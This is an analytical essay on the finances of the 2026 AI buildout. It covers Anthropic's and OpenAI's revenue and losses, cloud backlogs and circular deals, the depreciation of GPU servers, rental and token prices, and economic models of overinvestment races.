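| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic: computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Anthropic: operating profit or loss | –1.7 | 1.0 | –0.6 |
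| OpenAI: revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10 |
| OpenAI: adjusted operating loss | – | –10.1 | –10.9 |

Anthropic roughly breaks even. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025. It earned $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. The company attributed its third-quarter loss to $5 billion of short-term computing deals, about half of its computing bill, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised from investors and $131 billion still held. On that count, Anthropic has used about $10 billion of investors' money, and customers have paid for most of its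 computing.

OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Including stock-based pay, it spent $2.35 and lost $13.5 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, on revenue of about $35 billion. If cash receipts roughly equal revenue, investors will fund about 56 cents of each dollar it spends that year. For 2027, OpenAI forecasts burning another $40 billion on revenue of $105 billion, which would cut the investors' share to 28 cents.

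Over the summer, Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%, helped by new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The labs' combined revenue was $10.4 billion, $18.3 billion and $27.0 billion in the three quarters. Its growth slowed from 75% to 48%, but the dollar increase rose slightly, from $7.8 billion to $8.7 billion. Some of OpenAI's gain may have come at Anthropic's expense, but total revenue was still growing very fast.

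### How OpenAI came to have two run rates

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the figure was $50 billion, although OpenAI had lost no customers in between.

Part of the explanation is that the two labs book sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $30. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $30 of expense. OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records $70 of revenue and no expense. Both methods comply with American accounting rules and give the same profit, but Anthropic's gives higher revenue and a lower profit margin. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that investors wanted OpenAI's revenue calculated Anthropic's way, and that the $70 billion figure was an attempt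 to provide this.

*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) relays another account, which traces the figure to a single investor. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Reporters had put the run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, and adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion. That calculation would wrongly apply growth since the end of June to a mid-August figure. The $40 billion also included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

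OpenAI booked about $10 billion in revenue for the quarter, which supports a final run rate of $50 billion rather than $70 billion. If the run rate reached $50 billion after growing 70%, it started the quarter at about $29 billion. The average of the two is just under $40 billion a year, or $9.9 billion a quarter. If the run rate had instead grown from $41 billion to $70 billion, revenue for the quarter would have been nearly $14 billion.

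Anthropic's booked sales have likewise matched its run rates, as noted in the first section. The company calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and the latest month of subscriptions by 12, then adding the two (Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison 2026). For example, usage charges of $5 billion and subscriptions of $1.3 billion would give about $81 billion, the figure Anthropic reported for the end of October. The run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), it was $10 billion lower at the end of September than at the end of October, or about $71 billion.

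Anthropic's run rate grew by about 4.5% a month in August and September and by 14% in October. Over a year, the first pace would produce growth of 70% and the second nearly a fivefold increase, so a 2027 forecast based on a month or two of run rates depends heavily on which months are used. OpenAI's forecasts are hard to reconcile with each other. In October it told investors to expect a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, but its forecast of $35 billion in annual revenue leaves only about $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter, or $50 billion a year. Either growth has slowed since September or the $35 billion is a cautious or rounded number.

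### Cloud orders and the customers behind them

Cloud sales growth is accelerating. Amazon's cloud growth rose from 28% in the first quarter of 2026 to 39% in the third, and Google Cloud's rose from 63% to roughly 100%. Together they sold about $28 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier. Growth rarely accelerates at companies this large, so demand for computing has clearly grown.

Anthropic probably accounted for a large share of the increase. Its spending on computing and other infrastructure rose 382% over the same year, or by almost $8 billion a quarter. If all of that had gone to Amazon and Google, it would account for more than a quarter of their growth. Anthropic's true share is smaller because it also buys from Microsoft and SpaceX, but OpenAI's purchases would add to the two companies' combined share.

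The $1.69 trillion backlog of signed orders that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had in mid-2026 is even more concentrated. Microsoft told investors in January that OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion, or 45%, of its $625 billion backlog. Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion and, according to its prospectus, has committed at least $121 billion to Google for hosting. If all three commitments were in the mid-2026 total, they made up about 30% of it, not counting OpenAI's contracts with companies other than Microsoft.

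The value of these orders depends on whether the labs can pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November filing listed $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, so it must pay for that share whether or not it uses the capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the commitments total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments.

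Anthropic can easily cover the first year of payments, since it had about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and its share sale added almost $118 billion. After that, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, three times what Anthropic now spends on computing. To earn $1.72 in revenue for each dollar of those payments, as it did for its computing spending in the third quarter, it would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year. Growth of about 40% a year from October's $81 billion would be enough, and Anthropic is now growing much faster than that. However, the calculation leaves out any computing that it has not yet ordered.

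Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised cloud companies. Their contracts for future purchases were worth $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than one quarter's revenue. Most customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time. Anthropic is relying on this demand to meet commitments that last for years, which the cloud companies count as orders. A cloud backlog is therefore good evidence that the labs expect demand, but weaker evidence that their customers will provide it.

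Several facts support the companies' claim that capacity is short. Alphabet expected at the start of 2026 to lack computing power all year, and Meta has been offered more for its machines than it paid. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term deals are stronger evidence because Anthropic paid for the capacity. It paid more than under its long contracts, enough to reduce its margin, and suppliers with many idle machines could not have charged such a premium. But the deals are evidence of scarcity in only one quarter, when part of the demand came from labs training new models. OpenAI can outbid other users for a machine even when its customers do not cover the cost.

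### A circular deal, step by step

Skeptics object that suppliers are paying for their own sales. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is a good case because the amounts are public. *Meet the father of Claude*, an analysis by the investment firm InterCapital, describes their 2026 agreement.

1. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, with $5 billion up front.
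2. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.
3. Amazon added the commitment to its backlog and built data centers to serve it, which raised its capex.
4. As Anthropic uses the machines, its payments become cloud revenue at Amazon.
5. Anthropic sells the use of its models, partly through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon keeps a share of those sales.
6. As Anthropic's sales grew, new investors paid more for its shares. Amazon then raised the recorded value of its stake by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's own filing.

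Amazon's accounts show rising orders, rising sales and a large gain, but all three are linked to one customer, Anthropic. The gain is on paper, and it reflects the price of Anthropic's shares more than the return on Amazon's data centers.

Yet Amazon will have invested at most $33 billion in Anthropic, a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud, so at least two-thirds of the money must come from somewhere else. Anthropic's operations already bring in more cash than they use. The commitment averages only about $10 billion a year, roughly 5% of the cloud business's current annual sales. Amazon's investment mattered most when Anthropic was small and could not have bought so much computing without investors, of which Amazon was one of the largest.

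OpenAI fits the skeptics' description better, because investors cover more than half of its spending. The six companies in Bernstein and Cummings' study earn roughly $180 billion from AI this year. Even if all of OpenAI's $45 billion cash burn went to them, removing it would leave about $135 billion, or three-quarters. The true reduction from OpenAI is smaller because it also pays employees and smaller data center companies, but other loss-making labs and start-ups spend investors' money too.

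A harsher test removes everything Anthropic and OpenAI spend. Anthropic will spend about $31 billion on computing this year if its fourth-quarter spending comes to $12 billion. OpenAI's total spending is at most about $80 billion, the sum of its revenue and cash burn. Without the two labs' spending, the six companies would have about $70 billion of AI revenue. But this test also excludes the money the labs receive from their own customers, about $90 billion this year, so it measures how concentrated demand is. It would forecast revenue only if both labs failed and their customers bought no AI from anyone else.

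### What customers get for their money

If customers profit from AI, they will keep buying it, with or without the suppliers' help. But there is little direct evidence that they profit. Most executives in the survey described in the previous section had seen no effect on productivity. Suppliers and their partners offer success stories, such as PwC's report that it cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Such a story shows what is possible in one process, but not what the change cost or how much profit it brought.

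Customer spending is better documented. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who paid $100 a year ago now pays $900, including those who left, who count as zero. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, so roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales came from customers who were already paying a year before. Their increased spending suggests that they found the product useful.

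The number of customers that paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from 950 to more than 11,900. About 250 paid at least $10 million. The five largest customers accounted for around 25% of revenue in the first nine months, and no customer accounted for more than 10%. The top five's share was down to 21% in the third quarter, so revenue is becoming less concentrated.

Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so customers used much more than before. This supports the view that people find new uses for AI as it gets cheaper, though the evidence covers only one company and one quarter.

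But growth in spending is weaker evidence of lasting demand than renewals are. Many customers have been buying AI agents for less than a year, and some of their spending is experimental. A finance director may approve a bill that rises from $100,000 to $900,000 because it is still small next to the wages of the programmers who use the tool, but will ask harder questions about $8 million. Because usage charges make up 79% of Anthropic's revenue, cuts in customers' budgets would reduce that revenue within weeks.

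Customers also switch models. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Cursor built one of its coding models on a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which reduces what it pays the labs. Switching between labs hurts the lab that loses the customer but barely affects total demand for computing. When customers move to cheaper models, usage may stay the same while the revenue that has to pay for the data centers falls.

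### How many years of growth it would take

Under the assumptions of the $100 billion example, the six companies' AI capex from 2023 to 2027 requires about $690 billion of revenue a year, 3.8 times what they earn now. If revenue starts at $R_0$ and grows at a yearly rate $g$, the number of years $n$ that it takes to reach $R$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(R/R_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 100% growth a year, going from $180 billion to $690 billion takes 1.9 years. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates and for two other cases. One starts from $135 billion, which leaves out OpenAI's cash burn. The other starts from Exponential View's run rate of $175 billion for the whole industry and ends at Bain's $6 trillion a year.

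| Growth per year | $180 billion to $690 billion | $135 billion to $690 billion | $175 billion to $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% (revenue triples) | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 100% | 1.9 years | 2.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 4.0 years | 8.7 years |
| 27% | 5.6 years | 6.8 years | 14.8 years |

Excluding the investors' money delays the result by about five months if revenue doubles every year, and by a little over a year if it grows 27% a year. A drop in growth from 100% to 50% delays it by well over a year, whether or not that money is counted. For this generation of equipment, circular revenue therefore matters less than how quickly growth will slow.

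The history of other large companies is discouraging. These figures come from the companies' annual reports.

| Company | Revenue at the start | Revenue at the end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $34 billion (2010) | $386 billion (2020) | 27% |
| Google, later Alphabet | $38 billion (2011) | $258 billion (2021) | 21% |
| Apple | $65 billion (2010) | $234 billion (2015) | 29% |
| Facebook, later Meta | $41 billion (2017) | $118 billion (2021) | 30% |

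Apple's revenue fell 8% in fiscal 2016 and Meta's fell 1% in 2022, each after a period of rapid growth. Amazon had sales of $178 billion in 2017, about the level of today's AI industry, and took eight years to pass $690 billion. If AI revenue takes that long to grow as much, companies will by then have retired most of the chips they are now buying.

These comparisons may be too pessimistic because they describe single companies, while AI revenue belongs to a whole industry. They also leave out Nvidia, which more than doubled its revenue from $61 billion to $131 billion in the year to January 2025 and then took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026. But Nvidia's sales are the spending whose payoff is in question, so its growth does not show that AI's customers will increase their spending as quickly. Anthropic has grown faster than any company in the table and is about as large as the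 smaller ones were at the start. It told investors in its prospectus that it does not expect growth to continue at comparable rates and that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Most prospectuses include such warnings, but the slower third quarter gives this one some weight.

Percentage growth can fall a long way without making the investment fail. Suppose the two labs' combined quarterly revenue keeps rising by $8.7 billion each quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026. They would earn about $91 billion in 2026, $230 billion in 2027 and $369 billion in 2028. Growth would fall from about 150% in 2027 to 60% in 2028, but 2028 revenue would still be four times that of 2026, slightly more than the required multiple of 3.8. If the rest of the industry kept pace with the labs, the equipment that the six companies buy through 2027 would earn its return without the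 quarterly increase getting any larger.

The condition is demanding. The labs may be taking business from slower AI products, in which case the whole industry would grow less than they do. The labs also keep part of what customers pay, although much of that money has so far gone to the data centers as computing bills have risen. Each further year of construction raises the target, and Goldman Sachs expects another $4.14 trillion of capex from 2028 to 2030. If the two labs' quarterly revenue kept rising by $8.7 billion each quarter, they would take in only about $790 billion in 2031, far short of Bain's figure of $6 trillion by that year. The evidence on demand therefore supports the spending of 2026 and 2027 fairly well, provided the machines keep earning for as long as their owners assume. It gives much less support to the plans for the end of the decade, which depend on AI revenue continuing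 to double at a size where only Nvidia, among the largest technology companies, has done so.

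## How long the hardware earns, and at what price

The $100 billion example assumed that the chips earn revenue for five years, which put required revenue at about $29 billion a year. The next table changes only the chips' working life.

| Chips earn for | Yearly charge for the chips | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $24.1 billion | $41 billion |
| 4 years | $18.9 billion | $34 billion |
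| 5 years | $15.8 billion | $29 billion |
| 6 years | $13.8 billion | $26 billion |
| 8 years | $11.2 billion | $23 billion |

Shortening the hardware's life from five years to three would raise the required annual revenue by more than extending it to eight would lower it. On the $1.73 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects six companies to spend in 2026 and 2027, a three-year life would raise required revenue from about $507 billion a year to about $710 billion.

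### Why a working chip stops earning

Customers pay for the work a chip does. Suppose a new chip rents for $3 an hour and does three times as much work as an old one. Nobody will then pay much more than $1 for an hour on the old chip. If the old chip costs 40 cents an hour to run, the owner can still make about 60 cents an hour. When a later chip does ten times as much work as the old one for the same $3, an hour on the old chip is worth 30 cents, and the owner loses money by leaving it on, even if it still works perfectly.

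Newer chips also do more work per unit of electricity, so an owner may replace old chips that are still profitable. Suppose old chips use all of a site's power and bring in $4 million a year after running costs. New chips drawing the same power would bring in $12 million, or $5 million after a yearly capital charge of $7 million, so the owner would gain by replacing the old ones. If new chips are scarce or the site has spare power, the owner keeps the old chips.

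A chip can also move to easier work as it ages, from training models to answering users and then to jobs that don't need immediate results. SiliconANGLE argues that AI chips will therefore earn money for longer than two or three years.

Breakdowns matter much less. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects failure records for GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. An academic computing cluster with 608 of Nvidia's H100s and 448 A100s, the previous generation, had to replace only six GPUs. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, although the H100 rate is based on two replacements over five months. Critics often cite a failure rate of 9% a year from a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, but that figure counts interruptions, most of which a restart fixes.

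### What the companies assume

Companies choose how many years to spread the cost of their servers over. The table uses the useful lives that Sean (2026) compiled from annual reports in *GPU Depreciation Explained*.

| Company | Stated life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Cut from six to five for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Lengthened to 5.5 for most in 2025 |
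| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in the latest report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in the latest report |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Lengthened from five in 2023 |

Two smaller cloud companies were more cautious in 2025, when theCUBE Research listed Lambda at five years and Nebius at four.

Useful lives of three or four years used to be common, but all five hyperscalers have lengthened them, most more than once (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). Amazon went from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. The first change cut depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022, and the second cut it by $3.2 billion in 2024 (Hudson Labs, *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*). In January 2025, Amazon returned some equipment to five years, citing the faster pace of technology in AI. That change added $1.4 billion to the year's depreciation. Amazon also took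 a charge of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

Meta lengthened its estimate of how long its servers last on the same day that Amazon shortened its own estimate. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the effect of Meta's change at $2.92 billion less depreciation in 2025 and $2.59 billion more profit.

In July 2026, Microsoft extended the period over which it spreads the cost of data center buildings from 15 years to 25 (Fortune, 2026). In the $100 billion example, this would lower required revenue by only about $1 billion a year. The change had a larger effect on reported capex, because Microsoft will now classify more of its future data center leases as operating leases, which its capex figure excludes. As a result, its 2026 capex forecast fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion, according to CFO Dive, with no comparable cut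 in what it planned to build.

### Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American housing before the 2008 crisis, called assuming long server lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He thinks AI chips earn money for only two or three years. On that view, the five hyperscalers will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *The Useful Life Question* cites his estimates that 2028 earnings would be overstated by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

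His arithmetic is plausible if he is right about the chips. Meta's servers and network equipment had cost $98.0 billion by the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Spread over 5.5 years, that is $17.8 billion a year, and over three years it is $32.7 billion. The difference is about 16% of Meta's annualized operating income in the third quarter of 2026. His total of $176 billion now looks low for his own assumption, because capex has grown. If 60% of the five companies' 2026 capex goes to servers, a three-year life instead of six would add about $75 billion a year in depreciation on that year's purchases alone.

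Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a memo disputing the claim and insisting that its reporting is transparent. Alphabet's head of infrastructure had already said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, the AI chips it designs, run at full utilization. Nvidia's chief financial officer made the same point about the A100. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

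These companies all profit from long chip lives, and their evidence is about how busy old chips are. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that an old chip can be busy even if the accounting is wrong or the investment didn't earn enough. Nadella's argument has a further weakness, because software that speeds up every chip equally leaves old chips as far behind new ones as before.

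The word "fraud" is hard to defend. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) explains that American accounting rules treat a useful life as each company's own estimate, which auditors review. A wrong estimate counts as an error only if it was unreasonable given the information available at the time. Companies set these lives when most servers contained ordinary processors, and only later filled their data centers with AI chips. Usvyatsky criticizes them for not reconsidering those estimates when the mix changed. She expected companies with six-year lives to shorten them, as Amazon had, but the latest annual reports of Alphabet and Microsoft show no cut.

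### What old chips earned in 2026

Rental prices are a better test than the companies' statements, because outsiders set them. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. Zeoli's figures put the spot price for short rentals at $4.77 in mid-2024 and $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, just before Burry went public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said of the H100's generation, called Hopper, that "You couldn't give Hoppers away" once its successor shipped, as Dubach recalls.

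Prices then rose. One-year contracts cost $2.35 an hour by March 2026, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 in mid-October. Providers were advertising a median of $3.53, so quoted rates overstate what customers pay. H100 prices rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

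The A100, released in 2020, has the longer rental record. Amazon first rented it out at $4.10 an hour. It now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year, though part of the fall may come from comparing Amazon's list price with the prices of cheaper providers. Running one costs about 40 cents an hour, so a six-year-old chip still earns roughly three times its running cost. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029.

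This contradicts Burry's estimate of two or three years, at least for these two generations. Whether the chips were good investments depends on when the owner bought them. In Zeoli's example, a buyer pays $40,000 for an H100 in late 2023, including a share of the server and network, and rents it out 70% of the time. The buyer clears about $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. Discounted at 10%, those earnings are worth about $55,000, so the purchase would have paid off even on Burry's timetable.

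A later buyer who paid the same price but missed the 2023 rents would have found it much harder to recover the cost. The next table shows the net present value of a $40,000 H100 at three constant rents, assuming the same usage and running costs.

| Rent per hour | Earns for 3 years | Earns for 5 years | Earns for 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (contract low, October 2025) | –$20,200 | –$9,800 | –$5,300 |
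| $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | –$10,300 | +$5,300 | +$12,100 |
| $2.75 (spot, September 2026) | –$4,200 | +$14,600 | +$22,800 |

At October 2025 rents, the hardware would not have been a good purchase even if it had lasted six years. Rents then recovered by 65 cents an hour, which made the same purchase a good one, and neither side of the depreciation argument had forecast that. The recovery came during a shortage, when customers take whatever machines they can find. Higher component prices probably helped too, since they make new chips more expensive and old ones worth keeping. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, an investment newsletter's essay, reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its original $190 billion budget for 2026 to higher component prices.

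The chips companies are buying today may not repeat the A100's record, because Nvidia now releases a new design every year instead of every two. The retirement ages that defenders cite are also measured from launch, so they overstate how long chips bought later were in use. Google and Microsoft kept Nvidia's older chips in their clouds until seven to nine years after launch, but a chip they bought three years after launch worked for only four to six years.

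### Profits that come early

Zeoli agrees with the cloud companies about the chips' useful life and with Burry that profits look too good. They look too good because the companies charge the same depreciation every year while rents fall. Depreciation on the $40,000 chip is $6,667 a year for six years, which is 21% of the cash the chip brings in during the first year and about 56% in the sixth. Reported profit on the chip falls from $25,800 to $5,300 over that time. A method that charged more in the early years would follow the cash closely, and the total charge would still be $40,000.

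This matters mainly when a company owns more new chips than old ones. If a fleet grows 50% a year, 61% of its chips are two years old or younger. Zeoli calculates that depreciation takes 31% of such a fleet's net cash, but would take 40% if the fleet stopped growing. Margins would then fall by about nine points, even if accounting policy stayed the same and no chips failed.

Depreciation at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rose from 11% of sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 15% a year later and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs. AWS's operating margin was about 38% at both the start and end of that period because other costs fell as a share of sales, but Amazon can't offset rising depreciation this way forever.

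Cooper finds two more faults in the rules. American rules don't require a company to depreciate the parts of a server separately. Suppose a $100 server contains $60 of chips that last three years and $40 of other parts that last six. Depreciating them separately would mean charges of about $27 a year for the first three years, but using a single life of 4.2 years, the average weighted by cost, gives about $24. Companies also don't correct past profits when they shorten a server's life. If a company cuts the life of a $6,000 server from six years to five after three years, it has already charged $3,000 and must charge $1,500 in each of the two remaining years instead of $1,000. An overlong life therefore raises early profits and reduces later ones, when growth may have slowed as well.

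Falling rents affect the economics of the investment as well as its accounting. If the chips in the $100 billion example earn 18% less each year, as the A100 did, they must clear about $21.8 billion in the first of their five years and only $9.9 billion in the last. This raises the revenue required in the first year from $29 billion to about $38 billion. A data center that is half empty at the start therefore loses revenue in the years when its chips could earn the most.

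### The price of AI output

Rents depend in turn on what customers pay for the models' output, and that price is falling quickly. According to Dubach, output from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost about $20 per million tokens in 2020, and output from a comparable model cost about $0.07 by early 2026. That is a 280-fold drop, or about threefold a year. Dubach also cites a median rate of 50-fold a year from Epoch AI, but this can only describe short periods, since over five years it would compound to a drop of more than 300 million-fold.

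Companies that own data centers care more about the average price customers pay, which falls more slowly because customers switch to better models as they come out. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble* reports data from the research firm Yipit showing that this average fell from about $1.90 per million tokens in late 2024 to $0.65 in May 2026, roughly halving every year.

A lower price raises total spending only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. When the price halves, use must more than double. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. If it is constant, spending $S$ changes with the price $P$ as

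$$\frac{S_1}{S_0} = \left(\frac{P_1}{P_0}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, halving the price raises use by 41% and cuts spending by 29%. With an elasticity of 1, use doubles and spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises 2.8-fold and spending grows by 41%. The companies are counting on the last case. People in the industry often call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

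The evidence through May 2026 supported their view. Token use in the Yipit data rose about 19-fold over the same eighteen months, so spending rose about 6.5-fold despite lower prices. At the May price, though, those tokens cost only about $16 million a month, so the data must cover a small sample of customers. Lower prices also did not cause all of the growth, because models improved and AI agents use 10 to 100 times as many tokens per session as a simple chat.

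Spending growth slowed from 40% in October to 8% in November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% in the month, so use had to grow 64% to keep spending level. It grew 79%. Growth of 8% a month would still multiply spending 2.5 times in a year, more than the annual doubling that would bring the six companies to their required revenue in about two years. But if prices fell one more percentage point a month, a good part of that growth would be lost. The November figures are also weak evidence, because they cover a single month and were reported before it ended.

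The longer forecasts leave less room for prices to fall. The same essay cites a Goldman Sachs projection that AI agents will use 24 times as many tokens by 2030. If the average price keeps halving for four years, spending on agents would rise only 1.5-fold. The equipment bought through 2027 requires a 3.8-fold rise, which would be possible only if the price fell no faster than about 37% a year. Some customers are also reaching their budget limits. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months.

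### Who loses when prices fall

Chip rents rose in November while token prices fell. This can happen because a chip's revenue depends on how many tokens it produces as well as on the price of each. After a 39% price cut, a chip that produces 64% more tokens an hour earns as much as before. Better software and smaller models can provide such gains, but until they do, the AI labs' margins shrink.

Price cuts and costly short-term deals have squeezed Anthropic's margin. The share of revenue it kept after paying for computing fell from about 52% in the second quarter of 2026 to 42% in the third. Because those computing costs include training, this share understates the profit on serving customers.

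Open-weight models also push prices down. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any company with suitable machines can offer the model, and competition between hosts drives the price toward the cost of running it. Suppose a task needs 10 cents of machine time. A lab charges 25 cents, which leaves 15 cents for research and profit, while a host charges 12 cents for an open-weight model of similar quality. If the customer switches to the host, the lab loses the sale, but the owner of the chips still collects 10 cents.

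Switching between AI models is getting easier. Nadella told analysts in July that Microsoft offers 11,000 models through its cloud, and that the number of customers building with more than one provider had risen fivefold. According to spending data from the payments company Ramp, about 79% of OpenAI's business customers also pay Anthropic. Labs can still charge more for the hardest work, where cheaper models fail, but only while their lead lasts.

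The losses that the Jefferies strategist Chris Wood expects from cheap Chinese models would hit the labs first, then reach the hyperscalers through the labs' orders. Labs pay for training, and for commitments that run into the 2030s, partly out of the margin that open-weight models take away. A lab that loses this margin must raise more from investors or buy less computing. The companies that host open-weight models in its place would need machines to serve users, but they would not take over its contracts.

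## Whether sensible choices by each company add up to too much or too little

When a customer switches to a cheaper open-weight model, the customer gains much of what the lab loses. Companies have no reason to count their effects on others when they decide how much to build, so all of them could forecast demand correctly and their total spending could still be wrong for society. The difference between the private and the social return has three parts:

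$$\text{social} = \text{private} - \text{profit taken from rivals} + \text{benefits others don't pay for} - \text{harms others bear}$$

Suppose the last $100 that a company spends is worth $110 to it, so the spending makes sense for the company. But $40 of that $110 is profit taken from rivals. If users gain $50 beyond what they pay, the spending is worth $120 to society, and society would benefit if the company spent more. If users gain only $20, the spending is worth $90 to society, and society would have been better off if the company had stopped earlier.

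### The waste in a race

The standard model of a race comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the work that followed. Several equal rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If $V$ is the value of the prize and company $i$ spends $x_i$, its expected profit is

$$\frac{x_i}{x_1+\dots+x_n}\,V - x_i$$

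Each company keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. With $n$ equal rivals, each then spends

$$x = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

| Rivals for a prize of 100 | Each spends | All spend | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Four companies compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each spends 18.75, or 75 in total. They would do better to spend 5 each, which would leave their chances at 25% and give each an expected profit of 20. But if three of them spent 5, the fourth could spend 24, win 62% of the time and expect a profit of about 37.5. The others would then spend more too, until each was back at 18.75. At that level, each company is responding sensibly to the others and still expects a profit, but only 6.25.

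Overconfidence can make overspending worse. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models rivals who overestimate the effect of their own spending. If five rivals compete for a prize worth 100 and each believes its dollars count double, each spends 22.2, for a total of 111. Overconfidence also draws in more rivals, although extremely overconfident companies may spend less because they expect to win cheaply.

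A fixed prize describes AI poorly because data centers do useful work. Corchón's survey covers prizes that grow with spending. Suppose the prize is 100 plus 50 cents for every dollar that the four rivals spend. Each then spends 37.5, the prize grows to 175, and each still expects a profit of 6.25. Their shareholders would be better off if nobody had spent anything. But if users also gain 70 cents from each dollar spent, every dollar creates $1.20 of value, and society benefits from spending that the companies would prefer to avoid together. Corchón similarly finds that a planner would stop many contests that produce nothing, such as fights over a monopoly, but might subsidize research races.

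### Taking customers from rivals

A company that enters a market counts all the profit it makes there, including profit on customers it took from others. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the business-stealing effect. They show that when companies sell identical products above cost and must pay a fixed sum to enter, too many enter. In one of their examples, seven companies enter when the best number is three, and 26 enter when the best number is eight.

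The waste is smaller than these numbers suggest. With seven companies instead of three, the loss is only 7.8% of the most the market could be worth, because the extra competition also lowers prices. The loss is much larger if companies keep prices at the monopoly level, since new ones then keep entering until set-up costs use up the whole profit. AI prices have been falling fast, so the milder case fits better.

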